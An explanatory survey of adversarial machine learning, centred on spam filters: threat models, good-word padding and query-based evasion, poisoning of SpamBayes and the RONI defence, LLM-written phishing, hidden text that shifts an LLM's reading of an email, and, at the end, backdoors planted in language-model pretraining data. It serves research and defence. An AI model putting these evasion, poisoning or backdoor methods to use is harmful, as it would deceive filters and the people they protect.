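# Designing machine learning systems against strategic adversaries, and the assumptions that break

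## Learning systems with and without an opponent

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a junk mail filter, an engineer collects messages that people have already sorted and runs an algorithm that finds a rule to reproduce the sorting. Most of the theory assumes that the source of the examples does not react to the resulting rule, just as the weather does not react to a forecast. Adversarial machine learning drops this assumption and studies strategic adversaries, who observe or guess how a system decides and change their behaviour to get the outcome they want. Spammers and card fraudsters do this, and so does a loan applicant who pays off one credit card because a scoring rule rewards it.

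Early work centred on spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Researchers now also study image classifiers, chat models and AI agents. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

### Training, testing and the usual assumptions

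A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an email, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The true label is y. A loss function measures how bad a mistake is. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A more careful one is larger when a legitimate email is marked as spam than when spam gets through.

During training, an algorithm searches a family of functions for the one with the lowest total loss on a set of labelled examples. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) gives the usual form of this search, which adds a penalty for complicated functions to the loss so that the algorithm does not choose one that merely memorises the examples. The designer then runs the chosen function on a test set that played no part in training. If a spam filter lets through 10 of the 10,000 spam messages in the test set, the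 designer reports a miss rate of 0.1%.

That number describes 10,000 old messages. To read it as a forecast for next month's mail, the designer has to assume several things:

1. Past and future data come from one distribution. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) gives this as the typical premise of the field. Barreno calls it stationarity and explains why designers need it: nobody has the future data at training time, so loss on the old data has to stand in for loss on the new.
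2. The data do not depend on the classifier. People would send the same messages whichever filter the designer installed.
3. The labels are honest. Whoever marked a message as spam was trying to get it right.
4. Average error is what matters. It makes no difference which messages make up the 0.1%, or who sent them.

Designers usually also assume independence, meaning that no example depends on the others. An opponent can break all of these assumptions. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers who control some of the training data or later inputs can easily break stationarity, and can break independence by coordinating their inputs. They regard violations of stationarity as the fundamental weakness of learning algorithms. Designers can use algorithms with weaker assumptions, but these tend to need more data to reach the same accuracy.

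### What a threat model contains

If someone may be trying to defeat a system, its accuracy depends on who they are. A threat model is an explicit statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources an attack would take.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage they want to cause. An integrity attack makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, as when a spam filter lets an advertisement into the inbox. An availability attack makes the system useless to other people; Barreno's example is a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block a competitor's customers. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or the data behind it. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy also includes misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's protections to use the model for harm.

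An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. In gray-box cases the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up against the worst-case opponent, including one who mounts an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against the particular defence in use. Huang and colleagues apply a related rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They also warn against assuming the attacker knows too much. An opponent who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild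 the classifier exactly, and a designer who plans only for that opponent may be far too pessimistic.

Hiding the model protects it less than one might expect. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then apply that attack to the real target.

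An attacker's capability depends mostly on when the attacker can act. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a spammer misspells "viagra". Poisoning means planting data that a model will later learn from, such as messages a spammer sends so that the filter will train on them. Barreno points out that many kinds of system do badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns can learn a wrong rule from its attacker.

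Within either kind, it matters exactly what the attacker can control. The sender of an email chooses every word of it but not the routing information that mail servers add on the way. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who can insert a few examples with any content from attackers who can slightly alter many examples. A defence against one may do little against the other.

In the theoretical version of evasion that Huang and colleagues describe, a spammer starts with a message the filter would block and uses a limited number of probes to look for a passing message as close as possible to the original. Real spammers can stop sooner, because any message that gets through and still sells the product will do. But their task is harder in another way, because they have to write an actual email with the features they want, whereas the theory lets them submit feature values directly.

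Field evidence suggests that simple methods often suffice. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Attackers might also share costs. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe how one attacker's failed queries, normally thrown away, would be worth buying for another who wants to copy the same model.

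The 2025 taxonomy is NIST's latest final edition. NIST (2026) opened a draft of its successor for comment on 9 November 2026. The draft keeps goals, capabilities and knowledge as its headings and concentrates on attacks on AI agents.

### Three objectives

With a threat model in hand, the designer still has to choose what to minimise. Write E[…] for the average over the distribution of inputs and true labels. Ordinary training aims at low expected loss:

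E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

In words: how badly does the classifier do, on average, on inputs as they come? Nobody in this formula reacts to f.

Designers who fear evasion often aim at low worst-case loss instead:

E[ max over allowed x′ of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here an attacker takes each input x, looks at the classifier, and replaces x with whichever permitted variant x′ does the most damage. The average is still taken over the original inputs, but with the worst permitted change applied to each. The value of the resulting guarantee depends heavily on which changes are permitted. If the permitted set is too small, the guarantee covers attacks nobody will bother with, and if it is too large, no useful classifier can do well.

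The leader-follower game gives the opponent a motive and a budget:

choose f to minimise E[ loss(f(x\*), y) ], where x\* is the x′ with the greatest gain(f(x′)) − cost(x, x′)

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The designer commits to f first, choosing it with the opponents' responses in mind. Each opponent then sees f and makes whatever change benefits it most, or no change if none would help. Huang and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues with an early version for spam.

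The choice of objective can determine whether a change to a filter helps. Suppose a spam message scores 7 on a scale of suspiciousness, the filter blocks everything at 5 or above, and delivery is worth 3 units to the spammer. Lowering the score by disguising the message costs the spammer 1 unit per point. Getting below 5 costs slightly more than 2 units, so the spammer disguises the message. If the designer lowers the cut-off to 4, disguise costs slightly more than 3 units and the spammer gives up, but the filter also blocks honest mail that scores between 4 and 5. Under the worst-case objective, with changes of up to 5 points allowed, the new cut-off achieves nothing against this message, because that objective ignores the attacker's costs and the attacker can lower the score to 2.

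The worst-case attacker also aims only to cause loss. Barreno mostly assumes a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but concedes that real costs rarely fit this exactly. In the leader-follower game, the opponent's gain can have any relation to the learner's loss. For example, a loan applicant who games a scoring rule wants a loan and has no interest in the bank's error rate.

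### A thousand attempts

None of the three formulas accounts for how often the opponent may try. The filter with the 0.1% miss rate looks excellent on expected loss, but if one person makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one message gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That probability reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same message, resending a rejected message won't get it through, so the attacker has to change it each time. An attacker who learns from each rejection will usually need fewer attempts.

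The sender can also reuse a message that has passed once, because it will pass again as long as the filter stays the same. If the sender makes 1,000 attempts, finds one message that works, and mails 100,000 copies, the filter stops only 999 of 101,000 messages. Its attack success rate is then 0.1% per independent attempt, 63% per sender who tries 1,000 times, and 99% per message from this sender once the copies go out. Anyone who reports such a rate therefore has to state the denominator.

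The mail provider can also reduce the risk without improving the filter. If it cuts the sender off after 10 attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds falls to about 1%.

### Why ordinary drift is a different problem

Data also change without an adversary. People write more about parcels in December, slang changes, and a new phone introduces new words into email. This drift violates stationarity, but it would happen under any filter. The designer can retrain on recent messages and expect the new filter to do well until the data drift further.

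A strategic adversary changes the data in response to the filter itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this by replacing the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results when the designer deploys the model with parameters θ. Retraining therefore changes the distribution as well as the model. They prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

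Even when retraining settles, it can settle on a forecast that doesn't minimize error. Their toy case is a biased coin whose bias shifts slightly towards whatever the model forecasts. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast had no influence, and a tenth of the difference between the forecast and 50% is added to that probability. Retraining converges on a forecast of 72.2%, which matches the resulting probability of heads. It never reaches 75%, even though that forecast has a lower average squared error because it makes the coin more predictable.

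*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that if a designer keeps adjusting to opponents' current behavior, the process can converge to the outcome of a game in which the opponents move first and the designer responds. Retraining on data that attackers can influence carries a further risk. Huang and colleagues found that attackers can use repeated rounds of retraining to turn a weak attack into a strong one.

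Data can depend on the classifier even when there is no adversary. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely, without the borrower trying to fool anyone.

### Questions to put to each case

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the platforms around a model and failures that involve no adversary. Those exclusions are reasonable for a taxonomy, but a designer who copies a threat model from it can miss both kinds of problem. The questions below therefore cover more than the attack itself.

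- What did the designers assume about the data, the labels and the people behind them?
- Who broke the assumption, and what did they know and control?
- What did it cost them, in money, attempts or spoiled messages?
- What did the designers change afterwards, and did the change hold against someone who knew about it?
- Did the real harm come from the attacker the designers had imagined?

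## Spam filters and spammers who adapt

Naive Bayes became the standard way to build a learning spam filter soon after researchers first applied it to email in 1998. Its arithmetic is simple enough for anyone, including spammers, to work through by hand.

### How naive Bayes scores a message

During training, the algorithm counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contain each word. The logarithm of the ratio between the two shares is the word's log-odds, which serves as its weight. To score a new message, the filter adds up the weights:

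score = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

The first term reflects how common spam is. P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. This assumption is false, since messages that contain "San" often also contain "Francisco", but it reduces the calculation to a sum.

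The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In one set-up in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. Blocking a message then earns more points on average only if the odds that it is spam are better than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 5.5, about 1.7.

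Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and a filter has learned these invented figures:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.1% | +4.38 |
| free | 20% | 4% | +1.61 |
| order | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.61 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |

An advertisement with "pills", "free" and "order" scores about 6.7, or odds of 800 to 1 that it is spam, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" at the bottom, the score drops to about 1.4 and the message gets through. The odds still favour spam by 4 to 1, but the filter requires higher odds before blocking a message because the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is heavy.

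The advertisement still contains all its original words, and the counts used to set the filter's weights were correct. But those counts came from emails written before anyone used words like "meeting" to get past the filter.

### The cheapest disguise and the best reply

Spammers were already padding their messages this way by 2004, and engineers responded by rebuilding their filters by hand. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate the response, so they modeled the contest as a game.

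In their experiments the spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and pays for each change to a message. In the simplest version the only possible change is to add a word, at a cost of 1 point, so up to 20 words are worth adding. For a blocked message x, call the distance between its score and the threshold gap(x). The spammer then has to solve this problem:

minimise Σ cost(change) · δ(change)

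subject to Σ reduction(change) · δ(change) ≥ gap(x)

Here δ is 1 if the spammer makes a change and 0 if not, and reduction is the amount by which the change lowers the score. Each feature of the message can take only one new value. The problem is an integer program because the spammer can't make part of a change. In general it is as hard as the knapsack problem, but Dalvi and colleagues show that rounding the log-odds makes it quick to solve. If every word has the same cost, the spammer can start with the words that lower the score most and stop when the message passes. The pill advertisement has a gap of about 5.0, which no two words in the table can close, so its minimum-cost disguise costs 3 points. If the minimum cost is greater than the value of delivery, the spammer sends the original message.

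The filter's designer can work through the same problem for every possible spam message and predict its disguise. Spammers don't rewrite other people's honest mail, so only the spam probabilities need to change:

new P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The filter therefore assigns the pill advertisement with three office words at the bottom the same probability as the original advertisement, and blocks it. The calculation also helps honest senders. If a message looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise, a spammer would have disguised it, so the new filter treats it as legitimate.

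The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, the filters made these mistakes:

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed, plain filter | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked, plain / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – | 2 / – |
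| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Padding defeated the plain filter completely, but the adversary-aware filter recovered all of the lost performance. Synonyms worked less well for the spammer because most words have few of them. The adversary-aware filter also recovered less against synonyms, probably because they remove the words that indicate spam, which padding leaves in the message.

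### An opponent who expects the reply

Dalvi and colleagues tested their adversary-aware filter against exactly the spammer they had designed it for. The spammer knew all of the plain filter's weights, and the designers knew all of the spammer's costs. They accept that real opponents won't have such complete knowledge, but think each side could make a rough guess.

A more damaging assumption is that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to change. Taken literally, the new formula gives the undisguised pill advertisement a spam probability of zero, since no sensible spammer would send it without the disguise. A spammer who knew about the new formula could therefore send the original advertisement and get through. A designer in the leader-follower game would have to allow for this, but this filter is designed only to counter an attack on its predecessor.

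One possible solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists in a special case, where each change to a message either lowers the spammer's utility by one unit or is impossible. Computing it requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows.

The contest also ran for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and picked padding words to beat that model, and the filter then responded. With padding as the only attack, the filter's average score kept alternating between two values. Suppose "meeting" starts out as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers add it to their messages, so the next model trained on the mail stops treating it as a good sign, and they drop it. Then only legitimate senders use the word, the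 following model counts it as a good sign again, and the spammers return to it. Perdomo and colleagues warned 16 years later that retraining may never converge. The adversary-aware filter still beat plain naive Bayes in every round.

### What a spammer can learn from test messages

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who has to find good words by guessing or experimenting. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 messages from roughly the first week of May 2004.

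One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both add up word weights and compare the sum with a threshold, but maximum entropy chooses all the weights together to best predict the labels. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects labelling errors by users. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

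For each attack, they estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past the filter. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, because so many spammers had already padded their messages with random words that such words had become signs of spam. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them.

A better method was to look for words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. Public archives supply both kinds of text, so the spammer doesn't need access to anyone's inbox. With the best lists, the spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But a spammer without feedback can't tell which archive to use, so matching these figures would take luck. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735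 words. The reverse was true of old Usenet discussions.

A spammer with an account on the target service can learn what the filter blocks by sending test messages to that account. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one message that passes the filter and one that is blocked. It changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to this message, one at a time. Any word that gets the message past the filter is a good word. A longer version ranks the good words by testing them against suspicious ones.

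| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best archive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Thirty words were enough to beat either filter. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, but much easier to beat for a spammer who could test messages against it. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A few very informative words help a filter sort old mail, but they are also the most useful words for a spammer to discover. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to favour smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it still did worse than naive Bayes.

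Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on how much spam they help deliver. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 would be reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By that reasoning, spammers gain the most from testing against a large provider that uses one filter for all its users.

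*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that a spammer can evade a filter while understanding little of it. The paper considers a filter that adds up weights for words that are either present or absent. Finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet the spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the number of words. The spammer starts with a message that passes and moves it closer to the desired advertisement, undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with one, for as long as the result still passes.

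### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only one that worked. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain the same words. It could also give wrong answers at random to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer can average these out with more tests, and the deliberate errors make the filter less accurate.

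Frequent retraining worked. Before retraining, the attack with the best words made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages in which the spam contained good words, duplicating these messages to give them more influence. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and usually slightly more.

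In Lowd and Meek's test, the spammer kept using the old word list after the filter had been retrained. If the spammer looks for new words instead, the result depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter. Retraining also lets spammers write part of the training data, and researchers later used this to poison the SpamBayes filter.

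Speed is still a problem for email security companies. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) explains that filters improve mainly when users report messages that got through, and by then the attack has already succeeded. Cloudflare now uses large language models (LLMs) to label millions of unwanted messages by type so its analysts can notice new kinds of attack sooner. The labels showed a lot of phishing (email that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) disguised as ordinary sales pitches. After Cloudflare trained a separate model on these messages, user reports of ones the filter had missed fell from 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth. The drop is encouraging, but the count covers only messages that recipients noticed and reported, and it would also fall if attackers sent fewer.

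### Following the payments

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer earns 20 points as soon as a message arrives, whereas a real spammer who sells pills earns nothing until a customer pays.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam through to the payment. Over three months of 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites behind them. They concentrated on sites selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and software. These sites belonged to 45 affiliate programs. A typical program ran the shop and paid the spammer a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale.

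Levchenko and colleagues then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card number for each so that the card records would show which bank had collected the money. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. Only 13 banks appeared in the records. When the researchers weighted the programs by the volume of spam advertising them, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in the study. This figure assumes that all the sites in a program used the same bank, which held for nearly all of the repeat purchases.

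Merchant accounts were the hardest part of the business to replace. Spammers could buy many domain names for under a dollar each. Hacked computers in Asia, which could relay traffic to a shop, cost $5 to $10 per thousand. But the researchers found no provider that would open a merchant account in under five days, and providers also held back part of the money in case of trouble. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found only one new bank.

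Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain online card payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a modest number of undercover purchases, faster than sellers could open new accounts. The researchers had not tried this and expected political difficulties, although American card issuers already refused some payments to gambling sites.

A spammer who sells pills can't make up for losing a merchant account by rewording emails. Researchers and companies had focused mostly on delivery because it is the part of spam that users see. Cutting off merchant accounts doesn't work against phishing, though, because someone who steals passwords doesn't need one.

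### Verified senders and invisible words

Email providers now also check who sent a message. Under DKIM, one of the main standards, the sending domain attaches a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key the domain has published. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024. Authentication makes it harder to forge a bank's address, but it can't stop a criminal from registering a similar-looking domain and signing mail from it correctly.

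*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), a report by the email security company Barracuda, describes a campaign of this kind. Since April, the company had detected more than a million phishing emails offering gift cards and expiring reward points. The emails came from hacked legitimate websites or lookalike domains, and the attackers had set up DKIM on the domains they controlled.

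The emails also used a new form of the good-word attack. Each contained random stories or project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". Formatting code hid this text from the recipient by shrinking it to zero height or moving it about 10,000 pixels off the screen. In the 2004 game, each added word counted against the spammer because padding spoils the sales pitch. Invisible padding leaves the pitch intact, so the 20-word limit no longer applies, and a language model can write different filler for every email for almost no money. Barracuda counted emails that it had caught, so its million detections don't measure how often the trick succeeds.

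Some defences work at a lower level than words. Google's RETVec, a text encoder released in 2023, converts text into numbers so that a word and its misspelled variants come out similar. This helps with misspellings such as "vi@gra", but not with padding, because the added words, such as "puppy", are spelled correctly.

Hidden text can also mislead a language model that reads an email's source code. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes a phishing email in which a small amount of hidden text changed GPT-4o mini's reading from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before classifying the message. Hidden text can also serve as a warning sign, since it is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. But a filter can't block it outright, because newsletters use the same formatting to switch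 between phone and desktop layouts.

### Mail written by language models

Once a filter scores only the text the recipient sees, spammers again face a trade-off between innocent wording and an effective message. Language models ease that trade-off. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails using Distilled* (2026) found that LLM-written phishing emails were closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were. A filter based on word weights has less evidence to separate the two when the message itself uses words typical of legitimate mail. The LLM in this study was instructed to evade older detectors, so its emails may be harder to catch than the average criminal's.

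*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in its sample. For business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, the figure was 14%. The attackers used the models to polish their text and to produce many versions of one message. Barracuda had detected every email in the sample, so the figures apply only to attacks that were caught.

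There is less evidence on evasion itself. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) offers the most useful comparison. It tested the same phishing emails on Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint before and after an LLM rephrased them, and the rephrased versions were harder to detect. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested 63 emails written by GPT-4o on three large providers. According to Teesside University, Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The rate at which AI-written phishing gets through therefore depends on the filter.

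Spammers may not rely mainly on wording to get past filters. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (2025) examined ten months of phishing that had passed every security layer at five companies before recipients reported it. The linked websites checked whether a visitor was a person or a security scanner and hid from scanners, so studying them required building a special crawler. A filter that read email text perfectly could miss these attacks, because the evidence is on the website.

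### Fooling the filter and fooling the reader

A phishing email has to reach the inbox and then persuade someone. The Teesside figures cover only delivery. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured persuasion.

Researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person then received a phishing email with a harmless link. Of those who got a generic email, 12% clicked. A second group got a more convincing email written by human experts, an invitation to a research project, and 54% clicked. For a third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email without human help, and 54% clicked. For a fourth group, humans checked and corrected the tool's work, and 56% clicked.

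These rates are weak evidence about filters. The generic email started as real spam, and email programs sometimes blocked it, so Heiding and colleagues reworded it until all the programs they tested accepted it. They also sent the emails in batches of ten to avoid triggering spam filters. The 12% is therefore roughly the rate for a generic email once someone has got it past the filters.

The tie between experts and AI is also less exact than it looks. With about 25 people in a group, a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also altered the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and for unclear reasons 72% of their recipients clicked, compared with about 38% for the other 13. The trial does clearly show that the AI emails got more clicks than the generic one.

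*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier trial with 112 participants, in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed by hand. The newer tool used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so today's systems may well do better.

Cost matters more than a few percentage points of click rate. Researching a target and writing to them took the researchers about 34 minutes by hand. The automated tool did it for about four cents, and its profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. At that price, spammers can afford to personalize mass mailings, which used to be too expensive. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has good data on how many clicks lead to a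 theft, and they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing.

They also tested language models as detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails, including every one that the AI tool had sent to participants, and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the emails from the AI tool. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so Claude's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which no email provider could accept. The attackers also never saw Claude's verdicts, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer would first have sent a few thousand test messages to see which ones got through.

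## Attacks on training data

Retraining on new messages repaired Lowd and Meek's spam filters after the good-word attack. This works if the new messages resemble future spam. But spammers write those messages, and they can write them so that the filter learns the wrong patterns.

### How correctly labelled spam ruins a filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker aims to get legitimate mail blocked, so that the user stops using the filter and sees all the spam. To do this, the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient marks them as spam, and the filter learns from them the next time it retrains, perhaps a week later. The attacker can't choose the label or alter the headers.

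SpamBayes uses a relative of naive Bayes. It gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

raw score = (share of spam with w) / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w)

score = (0.5 + n × raw score) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word. The second line pulls the scores of rare words towards 0.5, so that a single message can't determine a word's score. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in an email and classifies it as legitimate, spam or "unsure".

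Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. In these invented figures, "meeting" occurs in 50 of the spam messages and 400 of the legitimate ones, and "scaffolding" in 1 and 20. The attacker then sends 101 emails containing both words:

| Word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| scaffolding | 0.07 | 0.83 |

The filter still treats "meeting" as a sign of legitimate mail, because hundreds of honest messages outweigh the attacker's, but it now treats "scaffolding" as a sign of spam. Checking the labels wouldn't help, because they are all correct.

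Nelson and colleagues' indiscriminate attack put a whole dictionary into each email. They added 101 of these emails to a spam filter's 10,000 training messages, making up about 1% of the total. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that with an English dictionary, the attack made the filter mark 18% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. With the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions, which include slang and misspellings, the figure was 37%, and a filter is of little use to people who have to search for over a third of their real mail among the spam. A hypothetical attacker who could include every possible word would have reached 96%.

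The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the emails were so long. At 2% of messages, the dictionary emails contained about seven times as many words as the original training set. A filter could refuse to learn from very long emails, but the attacker could then spread the dictionary over more, shorter emails.

The focused attack aims at one legitimate email. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor who wants a competitor's bid to disappear sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. The 2008 paper reports that a well-informed attacker can keep the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word, and 100 attack emails against a 5,000-message training set worked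 only 32% of the time. In Nelson's later tests, which used only longer target emails and gave the attacker exactly half of the words, 101 attack emails among 10,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, the defender measures what learning from it would do:

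1. Draw several small training sets, each with a separate quiz set, from mail whose labels are known.
2. Train one filter on each training set and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Compare their accuracy on the quiz set, and reject the message if it makes the filter unusually worse.

To decide what counts as unusual, Nelson measured the effect of 50 ordinary messages. RONI then rejected every dictionary email.

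RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised from 98% to 95%. The defender has to train several filters for every message, which takes a lot of computation. RONI may also slow learning, because the first examples of a new kind of spam can appear harmful when the filter has not been trained on anything similar.

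RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It caught 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. An attacker who knew all the words still kept the target out of the inbox 79% of the time. The quiz sets consist of old mail, while the focused attack makes the filter mishandle an email that hasn't arrived yet.

### Whether spammers did this

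In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, published two years before the SpamBayes attack, Graham-Cumming (2006) tried to settle a dispute between spam filter vendors. Vendors of other kinds of filter warned that spammers could poison Bayesian filters, while vendors of Bayesian filters said such tricks had little effect. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, used "poisoning" for both padding that gets a message past a filter and messages that corrupt the filter's later training.

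The published evidence came from experiments. Some attacks worked, but the attacker often needed feedback from the filter or a huge number of emails. Graham-Cumming's new attack took 341,700 extra emails to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concludes that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and recommends regular retraining as a defence, although Nelson and colleagues' attacker relied on it.

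Nelson later published four emails that colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. They consisted of strings of words, many of them rare, with no advertisement. Nelson calls them strong evidence of possible attacks, but too few arrived to poison a large provider such as Gmail. The sender's intent is also hard to infer from such an email.

### A near-constant number of documents

A large provider's best protection seemed to be its size, since a few hundred bad messages would have little effect among millions of good ones. Developers of language models could hope that the size of their training data would protect them too. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text taken mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish there, including an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears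 only when the input contains a particular trigger.

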